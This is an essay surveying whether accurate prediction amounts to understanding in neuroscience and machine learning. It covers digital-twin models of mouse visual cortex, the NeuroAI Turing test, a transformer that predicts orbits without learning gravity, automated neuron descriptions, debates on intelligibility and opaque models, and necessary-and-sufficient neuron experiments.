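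Later work used such images to break down a neuron's preferences further. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* treats a neuron's field of view as two parts, one fixed and one variable. To study the fixed part, the researchers kept the variable part unchanged and filled the fixed part with each of 10,000 crops from natural photographs. They used a model to predict the response to each combination, because an animal could not be shown that many images for every neuron of interest. They then did the same for the variable part.

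These experiments are the best argument for prediction as a test of understanding, because an accidental correlation in a set of photographs would be unlikely to hold in images so different from them. But the experiments change only the image, so a model could predict every result correctly and still be wrong about what would happen if a drug silenced half of the neurons.

### When is a model as good as another brain?

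A perfect score may be the wrong target for a model. Two monkeys' brains differ, so one monkey's neurons do not perfectly predict another's, even after correction for noise. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose judging models against this difference. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine's behaviour had to pass for a person's. In their version, its internal activity must also pass for a brain's.

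The experimenter chooses a measure of the distance between two sets of responses, then calculates it for every pair of animals and for the model paired with each animal. The model passes if the two groups of distances do not differ significantly and the model is not systematically further from the animals than they are from one another.

Some models already come close to this standard. Feather and colleagues report that these models reach roughly 90 per cent of the between-animal figure on common benchmarks from the macaque's inferior temporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects, and nearly as much in the mouse visual cortex. They conclude that the field needs new benchmarks more than further gains on the old ones. But in the monkey's dorsomedial frontal cortex, the best models fall far short of the between-animal figure.

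One weakness is that the test is less likely to detect a difference when there are few animals, and many monkey studies have only two or three. A poor model could therefore pass for lack of data. The result also depends on which measure the experimenter chooses. Feather and colleagues regard this as a virtue, since different questions need different measures, but it means we can't infer from a pass on one version of the test how a model would do on the others.

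### Good predictions from wrong models

A direct way to find out whether models that predict well have the right workings is to fit them to data from a system whose workings are known. Tatiana Engel and Mikhail Genkin, then at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, did this in 2020 with flexible models of the kind neuroscientists fit to recordings of brain activity during decisions. Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain* (2022) reports that they generated artificial data from dynamics they had chosen, fitted the models, and ranked them by how well they predicted new data. Sometimes the best predictors were the furthest from the true dynamics.

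To fix this, Genkin and Engel stopped choosing models by prediction alone. They fitted models to different samples of the data and kept the features that were consistent across samples, because noise varies from sample to sample while the true dynamics stay the same. The procedure still used predictions, as input to this second test, and it found the correct model of the artificial data.

Sometimes the data cannot distinguish between candidate models. In one language experiment, people heard four-word sentences at four words a second, and their brain activity showed rhythms at the rate of words, two-word phrases and whole sentences. Many took the slowest rhythm as a sign that the brain builds a representation of each sentence. Ten Oever, Kaushik and Martin (2022), in *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain*, show that a model with explicit sentence structure produces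 all three rhythms, but so does a model that only strings together statistical summaries of single words. Every sentence had its verb in the same position, and a verb recurring every four words is enough to produce the sentence-rate rhythm.

*Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes language models that predicted brain activity for the wrong reason. The models were trained only on text, yet they could predict activity in the auditory cortex, which responds to the sounds of speech. They could do this because their activations carry information about the number of letters in a word, and words with more letters usually have more sounds (though not always, since "though" has six letters and two sounds). When Toneva's group disrupted that information, the models could no longer predict auditory cortex activity. Toneva adds that the group noticed the problem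 only because neuroscientists already know the auditory cortex fairly well. In a less familiar area, researchers might have mistaken the accurate predictions for a discovery.

### Orbits without gravity

The most discussed experiment of this kind concerns planetary orbits. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses and could predict the planets' motion almost perfectly. Newton's laws later explained why the orbits are ellipses, and also explained falling objects and the tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that had learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn Newton's laws.

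They simulated planets moving around suns according to Newton's laws, wrote each orbit as a sequence of positions, and trained a transformer to predict the next position. It became very accurate, even for solar systems that it had not met in training. Then they trained it a little further on a small set of examples in which the right output was the force on the planet. Newton's law gives that force as

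F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already represented orbits in terms of masses and distances should have needed few examples. Instead its forces were poor, and when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got a nonsensical one. On a different sample of solar systems they got a different one.

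The test uses the way a network fills in gaps to identify its "inductive bias", the tendency to favor some rules over others. Any small set of examples fits countless rules, so the network's outputs on the remaining cases depend on this bias. Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two different positions can permit exactly the same next moves, and the networks tended to treat such positions alike. They had learned enough to predict the next move, which requires less information than the full state of the board.

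For the same reason, the result about orbits is less surprising than it sounds. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was an ellipse and a network could predict them all as Kepler did, without using forces. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* therefore gives good reason not to infer from accurate predictions that a network has learned physics, though it does little to show that networks cannot learn it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) looks to the network's inductive biases to explain why it did not learn gravity even with 20 billion tokens of training data.

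### Inside the mouse model

The same question applies to Wang and colleagues' model. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tried to answer it by studying the model as a physiologist would study an animal. They showed it 88 moving patterns, recorded from its units at each stage, and compared the results with recordings from the retina and V1 of mice.

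The part of the model that most closely matched V1 was in the middle. The model's core has an encoder, which processes the video in ten layers, followed by a recurrent stage, which combines new input with a memory of what came before. Averaged over four standard measures of similarity, the recurrent stage scored 0.53 against V1, and the encoder layers scored between 0.21 and 0.32. The recurrent stage also matched the retina better (0.40) than the early encoder layers did (0.26 to 0.33), even though the retina is where vision begins. The early layers also contained a large group of units that stayed active throughout and responded to every pattern alike, which no cells in the retina do.

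Even more oddly, the readout's units fell into separate clusters and behaved almost identically within each one, whereas real neurons of the same type vary. The model seems to produce lifelike outputs by combining a very large number of these uniform units in the right proportions for each neuron. Even then, too many of the predicted responses were brief bursts. Bertram and colleagues call the model a "partial digital twin".

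Their comparison covers one model and a narrow set of stimuli. It also assumes that the stages of a model should correspond to the stages of the visual system, an assumption Wang and colleagues did not need for their purpose. The internal differences may not matter for choosing stimuli, but they do matter for predicting the effects of damage or stimulation inside the brain, because the model's parts must then correspond to parts of the brain.

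### The dispute over models of human vision

Psychologists had raised a broader complaint about object-recognition networks, which many researchers describe as the best models of human vision. Bowers and colleagues (2022) argued in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that this reputation rests on predicting responses to collections of photographs, which cannot reveal which features produce the good predictions. Controlled experiments can reveal this by varying one feature at a time, and the networks did badly in them. For example, people shown a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin see a cat, but many networks classify it as an elephant. Bowers and colleagues concluded that the networks account for almost no findings from psychological research.

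The journal published many replies. Golan and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so one network's failure counts against that network, not the approach. DiCarlo and colleagues wanted critics to turn their findings into shared benchmarks and offer rival models that also take images as input. Both replies are reasonable, and neither group disputes that a high score on photographs leaves open which features matter.

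In a related argument, Malhotra and Bowers later suggested that models predict activity in the inferior temporal cortex largely because they process the backgrounds of pictures. Feather and colleagues reject this criticism because neurons in that area also carry information about things other than an object's category, so a model that ignored the background would be less like the brain. They accept that models fall short of people on many behavioural tests, and say that controlled experiments fit into their framework as one more choice of measure. That would narrow the disagreement considerably, leaving the question of whether to rank models by their average over many pictures or by a few experiments designed to separate hypotheses.

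### What more do researchers want?

Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, argue that even perfect predictions would not be an explanation. They cite Ptolemy, whose system of circles upon circles predicted the planets' positions well although its picture of the heavens was false. They also cite Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained further to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. It predicted better than established theories of decision-making, but critics found that in some cases it did so without any information about the task, by using regularities in the sequence of choices, and no human subject could decide that way. Serre and Pavlick think the mouse model's links to anatomy still do not reveal how the cortex computes. They are more hopeful about looking inside such models for mechanisms that neuroscientists could then test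 in brains.

The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* emphasizes how widely a theory applies. Newton's theory hardly improved on existing forecasts of where planets would appear, but it applied to problems that no one could even formulate with the older methods. A network with a patchwork of rules for orbits can predict where a point of light will appear, but it is no use for sending a rocket to the moon. The essay concedes that the public pays for cures and would probably be content with predictions that led to them.

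Gessell, in *(Behind The Stage of) Prediction and Topological Models in Neuroscience*, takes that concession further and asks what justifies preferring explanation at all. Gessell would choose a model that predicts who will get dementia over one that explains why people get it. That choice is sensible for deciding whom to watch closely, but for treatment it depends on what the model uses to make its predictions. *Trading places* gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug that relieves Parkinson's symptoms by raising dopamine and can also cause headaches. A model might correctly predict from a patient's headaches that the drug is working. Treating the headaches with a painkiller would make that prediction fail without changing the drug's benefit.

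*Trading places* describes a view in which causes are the predictive relations that persist when someone intervenes, and finding them requires measuring and manipulating the parts of the system. This partly supports Hempel's view that explanation and prediction go together, provided that the predictions cover interventions. Scores on held-out recordings do not test predictions about interventions.

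Toneva concludes that researchers should treat a trained network as a "model organism", like a mouse or a fruit fly. Such a network is complicated, nobody designed it to embody a theory, and researchers must study it before they can learn from it. Her group also trains language models further on brain recordings, which makes them better at predicting brain activity for new people and new stories, and then tries to find out what has changed. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) similarly treats TRIBE v2 as a complement to models built from receptors and circuits and a benchmark for them, not a replacement.

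### Predicting a unit from its description

Researchers who study language models have used prediction to grade explanations of single units. They reason that someone who reads a correct description of what a unit responds to should be able to guess when the unit will be active.

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They gave GPT-4 passages of text and a unit's activation on each word, and asked for a short description of what the unit responds to. A second copy of GPT-4 saw only the description and new passages, and estimated the activation on each word. They scored the description based on the correlation between the estimated and real activations. Encoding models are scored in much the same way, but they predict activations from a weighted sum instead of an English sentence. The team repeated this for all 307,200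 units of this type in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. A little over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but most scored poorly.

A description can score highly and still be wrong. Suppose a unit responds only to years from 2000 onwards and the description is "years". If the test passages mention only recent years, the description will do perfectly, and only a passage about an earlier year, such as 1848, would expose the mistake. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues (2023) took descriptions in which the original method had been most confident, checked whether each unit responded to everything its description covered and to nothing else, and found high error rates.

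Heap and colleagues (2025) tried the method on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, they extracted features from the activations with sparse autoencoders and had another model describe and score them. The scores were similar to those for trained networks. A likely reason is that even random weights pass on information about the input word, so a description such as "responds to the word 'the'" can be accurate even though it describes the text more than anything the network has learned to do with it.

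Huang and colleagues also tested whether changing a unit's activation changes the network's output in a way that fits the unit's description, as it should if the unit really carries the described concept. For the descriptions they tested, changing the activation had little or no such effect.

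## Must an explanation be simple enough for a person to grasp?

Anyone can read an English description of a unit, such as "responds to years", but the description may be wrong. A correct account of everything that a network or a brain area computes might run to millions of terms, and philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether anyone could understand a system through an account that long.

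### When a theory is intelligible

De Regt and Dieks refused to count the oracle as a scientific theory because nobody can grasp how it arrives at its predictions. They also proposed a test of when people can grasp a theory. By de Regt's criterion, which Chirimuuta quotes, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without working them out exactly, in at least one representation of the theory.

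Chirimuuta applies this to the simple model of a visual neuron. Let E be the total light on the region that excites the neuron and I the total light on the region that inhibits it:

response = g(E − I)

The function g turns the difference into a firing rate, which never falls as the difference grows. Suppose the exciting region is a small disc and the inhibiting region is a ring around it. A scientist can see without calculating that a growing spot of light will raise the response until the spot fills the disc, then lower it as the spot spreads onto the ring. Someone with only a trained network would have to run it on spots of many sizes to discover this.

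The context C includes the scientists' skills and background knowledge, so a theory that fails the test for one generation can pass it for the next. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues expect trained networks to seem less mysterious to the people who work with them than to outsiders. Besides intelligibility, de Regt requires an explanation to be consistent and to fit the observations, as Räz and Beisbart (2022) summarise his account in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*.

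### Two cases of a trade-off

Chirimuuta argues that the models that now best predict neurons' activity do less to help scientists understand them. One of her cases concerns devices that let users move a cursor or robotic arm with their brain activity. Electrodes record neurons in the motor cortex, and a program called a decoder works out which movement the user intends.

For nearly three decades, researchers used a decoder called the population vector algorithm. It assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction of movement, θₚ, and fires less the further the intended direction θ is from it:

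firing rate = b + m cos(θ − θₚ)

Here b and m are constants. The decoder represents each neuron as an arrow pointing in the neuron's preferred direction, with a longer arrow for faster firing, and adds up the arrows. If a neuron that prefers "down" has an arrow three times as long as one that prefers "left", the predicted movement is about 18 degrees left of straight down.

The algorithm falsely assumes that typical neurons follow the cosine curve and that the motor cortex represents all directions equally. It was still surprisingly useful, and the error from the uneven representation of directions did little harm when someone was controlling a device in real time. A later decoder, the Kalman filter, kept a linear relationship between firing and movement but combined each new reading with a prediction of where the movement was heading, which made its output less jittery.

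Then Sussillo and colleagues trained a recurrent network to go directly from recordings to movements, without assuming what the neurons represent. It was faster and more accurate than the Kalman filter. It could also learn from months of recordings, which helped it handle day-to-day changes in the neurons' responses. But the researchers could not describe, even roughly, how firing rate relates to the intended movement, a relation the cosine equation gives directly.

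Models of the visual system changed in a similar way. The disc-and-ring model predicts responses to dots and bars fairly well but fails on natural images. Neuroscientists added terms for inhibition between neurons with different preferences and for correlations between neurons, but the models still fell short. In 2016 McIntosh and colleagues trained a network on the retina's responses to 25 minutes of moving images. Even a network trained only on white noise, like the snow on an untuned television, predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well, which earlier models could not do. The neuroscientist Adrienne Fairhall, whom Chirimuuta quotes, says that such networks often predict better, "but maybe you're giving up an intuition about what's going on".

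According to Chirimuuta, four properties make the older models intelligible. They include a picture of how neurons might be connected and explicit assumptions about what the neurons represent. They are linear or nearly linear, which makes the effect of a change easy to predict. Researchers can also write down the function that turns their inputs into outputs, whereas a trained network's function is only implicit in its weights. Until someone makes that function explicit, researchers can't ask why the neurons compute it rather than another function. One possible answer is that it represents natural scenes efficiently.

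Chirimuuta thinks the trade-off would remain even if better methods one day recovered the function, because the equation would be nonlinear and have far more terms than the old ones. A neuroscientist looking at it would get no sense of what happens when one variable changes. Chirimuuta doesn't claim that the trade-off holds throughout science, but she expects it wherever a system is too complicated for simple functions and researchers want to predict its behavior outside simplified laboratory conditions.

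### Understanding without literal truth

If the simple models are false but provide more understanding, then understanding does not seem to have to consist of true statements. Chirimuuta accepts this conclusion, as does de Regt (2015) in *Scientific understanding*, which makes intelligibility, rather than truth, the crucial condition on a theory. They have a good reason, which is that a model that copied every feature of the brain would be as hard to follow as the brain itself, so people have to leave out some features and distort others.

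But the two cases are also compatible with the more cautious view that understanding a neuron through a false model requires true beliefs about when the model works. A scientist can correctly believe that a neuron responds to dots and bars almost as if it were adding and subtracting light, and that it stops doing so for photographs. The equation is false of the neuron, but she needs her true belief about when it works to judge how the neuron would respond to a different stimulus. Someone who trusted the equation for every stimulus would be wrong about photographs and, to that extent, would not understand the neuron. De Regt's own requirement that an explanation fit the observations has a similar effect, since the simple models meet it only within limits.

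### Learning about the brain from a model that is hard to follow

In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner grant that simple models are easier to understand. But they argue that neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and that a model which is hard to understand may help them do that better.

Their example is a behaviour that depends on five factors. Bob predicts it by adding up two numbers, x₁ + x₂. He understands this model perfectly and never makes a mistake with it. Alice has a model with all five factors, and estimates in her head

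0.8x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

She sometimes mixes up the multipliers and always leaves out the fifth factor, but her predictions are better than Bob's. Crook and Kästner therefore say that, other things being equal, she understands the behaviour better than he does, even though her understanding of her model is poorer.

Crook and Kästner also distinguish an explanation that nobody has supplied from one that is not simple. Training produces a network without an explanation of how it works, but researchers can look for one afterwards. Crook and Kästner cite the part of an image network, InceptionV1, that detects curves. This part has more than 50,000 parameters, yet Cammarata and colleagues were able to describe the algorithm it carries out in a few English sentences and then rebuild it by hand.

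That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the weights must remain unreadable, but Chirimuuta's point about equations with too many terms assumes that somebody has already recovered the equation. Alice can understand her model because it has only five terms and the one she ignores matters little. Suppose instead that a response is the sum of 10,000 independent terms that contribute equally. The five that Alice can keep in mind would then account for 0.05 per cent of the variation. If each term contributed half as much variation as the one before, the first five would account for 97 per cent. The value of partly grasping a complicated model therefore depends on how quickly the terms become unimportant, and the example doesn't show how quickly this happens in real networks.

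Crook and Kästner's stronger argument is that scientists can learn simple things from complicated models by experimenting on them. Kozachkov and colleagues trained recurrent networks to hold items in memory, some with connections whose strength changed briefly after use and some without. Both kinds resisted distraction, but those with the changing connections were more robust to damage and behaved more like the prefrontal cortex. This suggests that brief changes in synapses help the brain to remember, and nobody had to read an equation with thousands of terms to learn it.

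Chirimuuta could accept this, since she claimed that opaque models do not enhance understanding by themselves. The trade-off then holds between individual models but not for research as a whole. It is still disputed whether experiments on networks will produce equally short lessons about the functions that neurons compute, the subject of her two cases.

### Do we need to know how the model works?

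Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, goes further than Crook and Kästner. She argues that the main limit on our understanding is a lack of evidence connecting a model to the world, and that our ignorance of how the model works matters much less.

Sullivan begins with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Coins of two kinds lie on a checkerboard with some empty squares. If more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. This continues until no coin has to move, and by then the board is segregated. Programmers have since written the model in many ways, but knowing which programming language they used doesn't help anyone understand segregation. Researchers instead needed evidence that people's preferences affect where they live in this way, and limited evidence arrived about twenty years after the model.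 Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

Sullivan thinks the same is true of Deep Patient, a network trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people. It predicted 78 conditions, including schizophrenia, more accurately than competing models, although one of its makers said they did not know how it worked. She thinks its success explains how so many diseases can be predicted from records, but not why a particular patient falls ill. She attributes this gap mainly to a lack of evidence about how the indicators it uses relate to the disease.

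Räz and Beisbart object that the comparison with simple programs fails. One of Sullivan's examples is a program that calculates factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. We can ignore how it works because we already know which function it computes. But a network that recognises handwritten digits in black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, or about 10²³⁶, and people have labelled only 70,000 of them in the standard collection. Nobody can state the function that classifies all the others correctly, or the function the network actually computes. Schelling, by contrast, chose his rules himself, and anyone can reason about them.

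Sullivan believes that indirect checks provide enough insight into a network. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of a picture that most affect its classification. Räz and Beisbart answer that such a map only shows how small changes to one picture affect its classification. They add that some popular methods for making the maps have failed basic tests of whether the maps depend on what the network has learned.

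Räz and Beisbart's most important objection is that the two kinds of ignorance are hard to separate. A network can predict well for the wrong reasons. One hospital model did this, and although it was mostly accurate, it made harmful predictions about some patients. To find out whether the indicators Deep Patient uses are causes of schizophrenia, we first have to know which indicators it uses, and that is knowledge of the network. The objection seems right for anyone who wants to explain the disease. Räz and Beisbart concede that an opaque network can provide a weaker kind of understanding by revealing correlations and suggesting what to investigate next.

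### Can anyone shorten a network?

Lillicrap and Kording suspect that no short account of a trained network exists, and they explain why by comparing two board games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. For Go, they knew of no compact way to judge a position, although people had long tried to distil the game into books. Any small set of rules for playing Go well leaves out others that would still improve a player's game considerably. They put the number of reasonably likely games at around 10¹⁶⁰⁰, so a rule that excluded half of them would leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹.

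A game can have a short winning strategy even if the number of possible games is astronomical. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of matches from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last match wins. With large heaps, the number of possible games is astronomical, yet a player in a winning position can win by writing the heap sizes in binary, one above the other, and always leaving an even number of ones in each column. So people's failure to find a short strategy for Go is better evidence that there isn't one than the number of possible games is.

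Lillicrap and Kording report similar evidence from artificial networks. Researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. They also struggled to put even a network for handwritten digits into a form that people could read. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the world that such networks learn about, which is full of facts that no general principle implies. Adults know, for instance, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that in one famous song they are red. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and seem to store over a megabyte of information about their language alone, so a full description of a system that knows as much as a person cannot be very short.

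The argument is convincing about working copies. Lillicrap and Kording set a similarly high standard when they say that a useful description of a network should let a programmer write an equally good network directly, without training. But a person can understand how a dictionary works without knowing every word in it. She needs to know that the entries are in alphabetical order and that each word comes with its meaning. Lillicrap and Kording allow for something like this when they hope that people may be able to understand how a brain turns its stored information into computation, even if there is too much information to communicate.

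De Regt's criterion is also less demanding than theirs, since it requires only that people foresee characteristic consequences. Physicists do this for a gas using a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, without tracking individual atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains can be described this way, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and bear traces of the animal's whole life. They accept that a rough description might be useful for something like eye movements. They expect any short description of object recognition to fail as a working model, though it might help a person see in outline what the system does.

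### Understanding how a system learned

The code that trains a network is short even when the trained network has no short description. Lillicrap and Kording therefore advise neuroscientists to study how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. For a network, this means knowing its objective (the measure of error that training reduces), its learning rule (how each weight changes) and its architecture (how the units are connected).

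Both men also co-wrote *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (Richards and colleagues, 2019), which organises research on the brain around the same three components. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) presents an earlier version of the idea, proposing that the brain optimises many objectives, which vary between regions and change as it develops. In practice, researchers build networks with different objectives, architectures, learning rules and training data, and see which ones best match neural activity and behaviour.

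Lillicrap and Kording are hopeful that brains can be explained simply enough for a person to grasp, because an animal inherits its learning rules and basic anatomy, and human DNA holds at most 6 billion bits. That limit is still large, since 6 billion bits is 750 megabytes, while 100,000 numbers at 32 bits each take up 0.4 megabytes. Their hope depends on most DNA having little to do with the brain, and they admit that they don't know how much information the non-coding parts carry.

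Someone who knows the whole recipe for an image network still can't explain why the network labels a particular picture "cat". If she also has the training pictures and the initial weights, she can repeat the training and run the picture through the result. But she will only have reproduced the network's millions of weights, and will understand them no better than before.

She learns much less from the recipe without the training data. Räz and Beisbart describe an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels on a set of training pictures. Networks that learned to classify new pictures when trained on correct labels could also learn the shuffled labels, but only by memorising them. The architecture and learning rule therefore don't even determine whether a network memorises its examples or finds something general in them.

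Knowing a network's task is not enough to understand the network either. Song, Yang and Wang (2016) point out in *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks* that training specifies the output researchers want but not how the network should produce it. The researchers who built the orbit-predicting transformer knew exactly how they had trained it, but still had to run experiments to find out whether it had learned about forces.

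A theory of training can reveal some of a network's internal structure. When a network learns to sort pictures into classes, its last hidden layer tends to give very similar activations to all pictures of the same class. The class averages end up equally far apart, so three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, theorists have explained this arrangement as the one that minimises the training objective under certain conditions. Someone who knows the theory can predict the arrangement without inspecting any weights, but can't tell from it whether the ears or the whiskers led the network to classify a particular picture as a cat.

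So knowing the training recipe mostly helps answer questions about what would happen if the training were different. Those answers are useful to people who build networks, and Lillicrap and Kording's advice is sensible for them. But knowing the recipe is a poor substitute for explaining how the finished network handles an input.

With brains, researchers also have to find out what the recipe is. *Beyond the reducing valve* (2026) cites a large comparison in which networks with very different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual responses almost equally well. Such similar scores give researchers little reason to choose one objective over another.

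### Training theory and mechanistic study

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposes a division of labour between a theory of training, which it calls "learning mechanics" and compares to physics, and mechanistic interpretability, which it compares to biology. It argues that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because researchers lack access to them. It also argues that learning mechanics should leave out detail for the sake of insight, as a map must to be smaller than the world.

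Learning mechanics describes quantities such as error rates and the average behaviour of weights, but has no terms for what a network's activations mean. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify those meanings, but it relies heavily on human judgement and on assumptions that nobody has derived, such as the assumption that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. A theory of training could show when these assumptions should hold. It could also explain why a mechanism forms, and why it sometimes forms suddenly.

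Interpretability researchers, in turn, give theorists specific things to explain. For instance, they have found that networks trained on certain arithmetic problems represent numbers as combinations of waves, and theorists have since tried to work out why training leads to this. Without that finding, theorists would have had little reason to look for waves.

Biologists are in a similar position with evolution. Natural selection explains why animals have hearts, but William Harvey worked out how blood circulates by dissection and experiment, more than two centuries before Darwin. The proposed partnership is therefore more promising than relying on learning rules alone, although most of its promised results have not yet been achieved.

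### Whose grasp counts?

Lillicrap and Kording also mention the possibility that people can never understand a network trained on a complicated task, but that a future AI with superhuman abilities could. Some philosophers separate explanation from understanding, and Colaço and colleagues describe the view that a model can explain something even if people barely understand the model. On this view, an AI system might have an explanation of a network that is correct but too long for any person to survey.

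It is less clear whether the AI would understand the network. De Regt's criterion refers to scientists, but it would be odd to exclude a system just because it isn't human. A system that could keep track of 10,000 interacting terms might foresee the effect of changing one of them, so an equation too complex for us to grasp might be intelligible to it. But the criterion distinguishes recognising a consequence from calculating it, and it is hard to say what that difference would be in a computer program.

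Even if the AI understood the network, people would not automatically understand it too. Someone who could only ask the AI for predictions would have no explanation of them. But the AI might be able to pick out the few terms that matter for a particular question and describe them briefly. A person could then understand, for example, why the network misclassified one picture without surveying the whole network.

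Work on automated interpretability already aims for short answers of this kind. The agents that Khan and colleagues tested had mixed success at writing descriptions of a circuit's components for people to read. Those circuits were tiny, so the results are little evidence about explanations that are too long for a person to grasp.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* responds to the objection that human theorists are wasting their time because AI will understand itself before we do. It argues that theory is already useful, and that breakthroughs will probably come from scientists working with AI rather than from AI alone. It also argues that people who want to oversee AI systems need a theory they can follow, unless they are willing to let those systems police themselves. The oversight argument would hold even if the forecast about breakthroughs turned out to be wrong. It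 is a good reason to want human understanding, but it doesn't show that human understanding is the only kind.

People could at least test whether an AI understands a network that they don't. They could examine the AI as Scriven thought teachers examine students, by asking it questions, such as what would happen if a particular part of the network were changed. They could then check its answer by changing that part, which wouldn't require them to understand the network.

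## What does switching a part off or on show?

Neuroscientists also test claims about a system by changing one of its parts. In the standard experiment, they silence a group of cells and, separately, stimulate the same cells. They call the cells necessary for a behaviour if silencing them stops it, and sufficient if stimulating them starts it.

### Explaining by saying what would change

James Woodward argues in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) that an explanation shows how an outcome would change under interventions. This view is the best-known reason for thinking that switching a part off or on can help to explain anything. It belongs to a family of theories that treat causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*.

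Van Bree (2023), in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, gives the example of a speedometer. Its pointer predicts a car's speed, just as the shadow predicted the flagpole's height, but pushing the pointer to 100 won't make the car go faster, whereas pressing the accelerator will.

Woodward adds that the relation must hold over some range of interventions, which he calls invariance. A spring's pull, for example, grows in proportion to its stretch, but only up to a limit.

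An intervention must also affect the outcome only through the part the experimenter means to change, which is hard to ensure in a brain. Many experiments use optogenetics, in which scientists give chosen cells a light-sensitive protein and switch them on or off with light. Bernard (2020), in *Optogenetics*, lists other ways the procedure might affect the animal. The light warms the tissue, the virus that delivers the protein can alter cells, and the optical fibre damages the regions it passes through. The animals also often live alone to protect the equipment, and isolation is very stressful for rodents.

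### Command neurons

Scientists first argued at length about necessary and sufficient neurons in work on small animals. In the 1960s Kazuo Ikeda, in Wiersma's laboratory at Caltech, stimulated crayfish neurons one by one. *Acute Genetic Manipulation of Neuronal Activity for the Functional Dissection of Neural Circuits* recounts that he found some that could turn on or off the rhythm of the swimmerets, small limbs under the animal's body. He named them command neurons.

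Others used the name loosely, often for any neuron that produced some movement when an experimenter stimulated it. Kupfermann and Weiss (1978), in *The command neuron concept*, proposed a stricter definition. A command neuron had to be both necessary and sufficient for starting a given behaviour, and they set out three tests:

- Record the neuron while a stimulus evokes the behaviour.
- Remove the neuron and show that the stimulus no longer evokes the behaviour.
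- Fire the neuron in its normal pattern and show that the complete behaviour occurs.

The words "in its normal pattern" matter because an electrode can force a neuron to fire in ways it never does by itself. Kupfermann and Weiss also allowed for a "command system", a group of neurons that passes the tests together even if no member passes them alone.

Very few neurons have been shown to be both necessary and sufficient for a behavior. *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (Neurocritic, 2018) reports one count of three: one in the lobster, one in the sea slug Aplysia and one in the fruit fly. Even the Mauthner cell, which triggers a fish's fast escape, does not qualify, because goldfish that have lost it can still make a fast start through other pathways.

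In larger nervous systems, scientists usually look for command systems instead. *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour* describes one in larval zebrafish. Activating just one of these neurons could make a fish hunt when there was no prey, and destroying them impaired natural hunting.

### Two pathways

Suppose two pathways, A and B, lead to a behaviour. In one animal, either pathway alone is enough to produce it, while another animal needs both.

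| A active | B active | Behaviour if either is enough | Behaviour if it takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes | no |
| yes | yes | yes | yes |

Two pathways, A and B, may each be sufficient but not necessary for a behaviour, or each be necessary but not sufficient. An experimenter who can reach only A can usually tell which is true by silencing A during natural behaviour, when B is also active, and stimulating A at rest, when B is quiet.

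But her conclusion depends on whether B is active. Suppose B is inactive throughout the experiment in the first animal, perhaps because of an anaesthetic, and active throughout in the second.

| Circuit | State of B | Silencing A | Stimulating A | Verdict on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | active with A, quiet at rest | behaviour continues | behaviour starts | sufficient only |
| Either is enough | always quiet | behaviour stops | behaviour starts | necessary and sufficient |
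| It takes both | active with A, quiet at rest | behaviour stops | nothing happens | necessary only |
| It takes both | always active | behaviour stops | behaviour starts | necessary and sufficient |

So two circuits with opposite logic can both be called "necessary and sufficient", and the results for A would not distinguish them.

Real brains contain both arrangements. Monkeys can make rapid eye movements through either the frontal eye field, in the cortex, or the superior colliculus, in the midbrain. Stimulating either one moves the eyes. According to *Methods matter*, destroying one causes only temporary problems, while destroying both causes lasting ones. *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons* (1990) describes a large neuron that Kupfermann and Weiss had studied in Aplysia. Stimulating it never evoked any behaviour, although it had so many connections that it seemed an ideal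 command neuron. It had little effect unless other neurons were active too.

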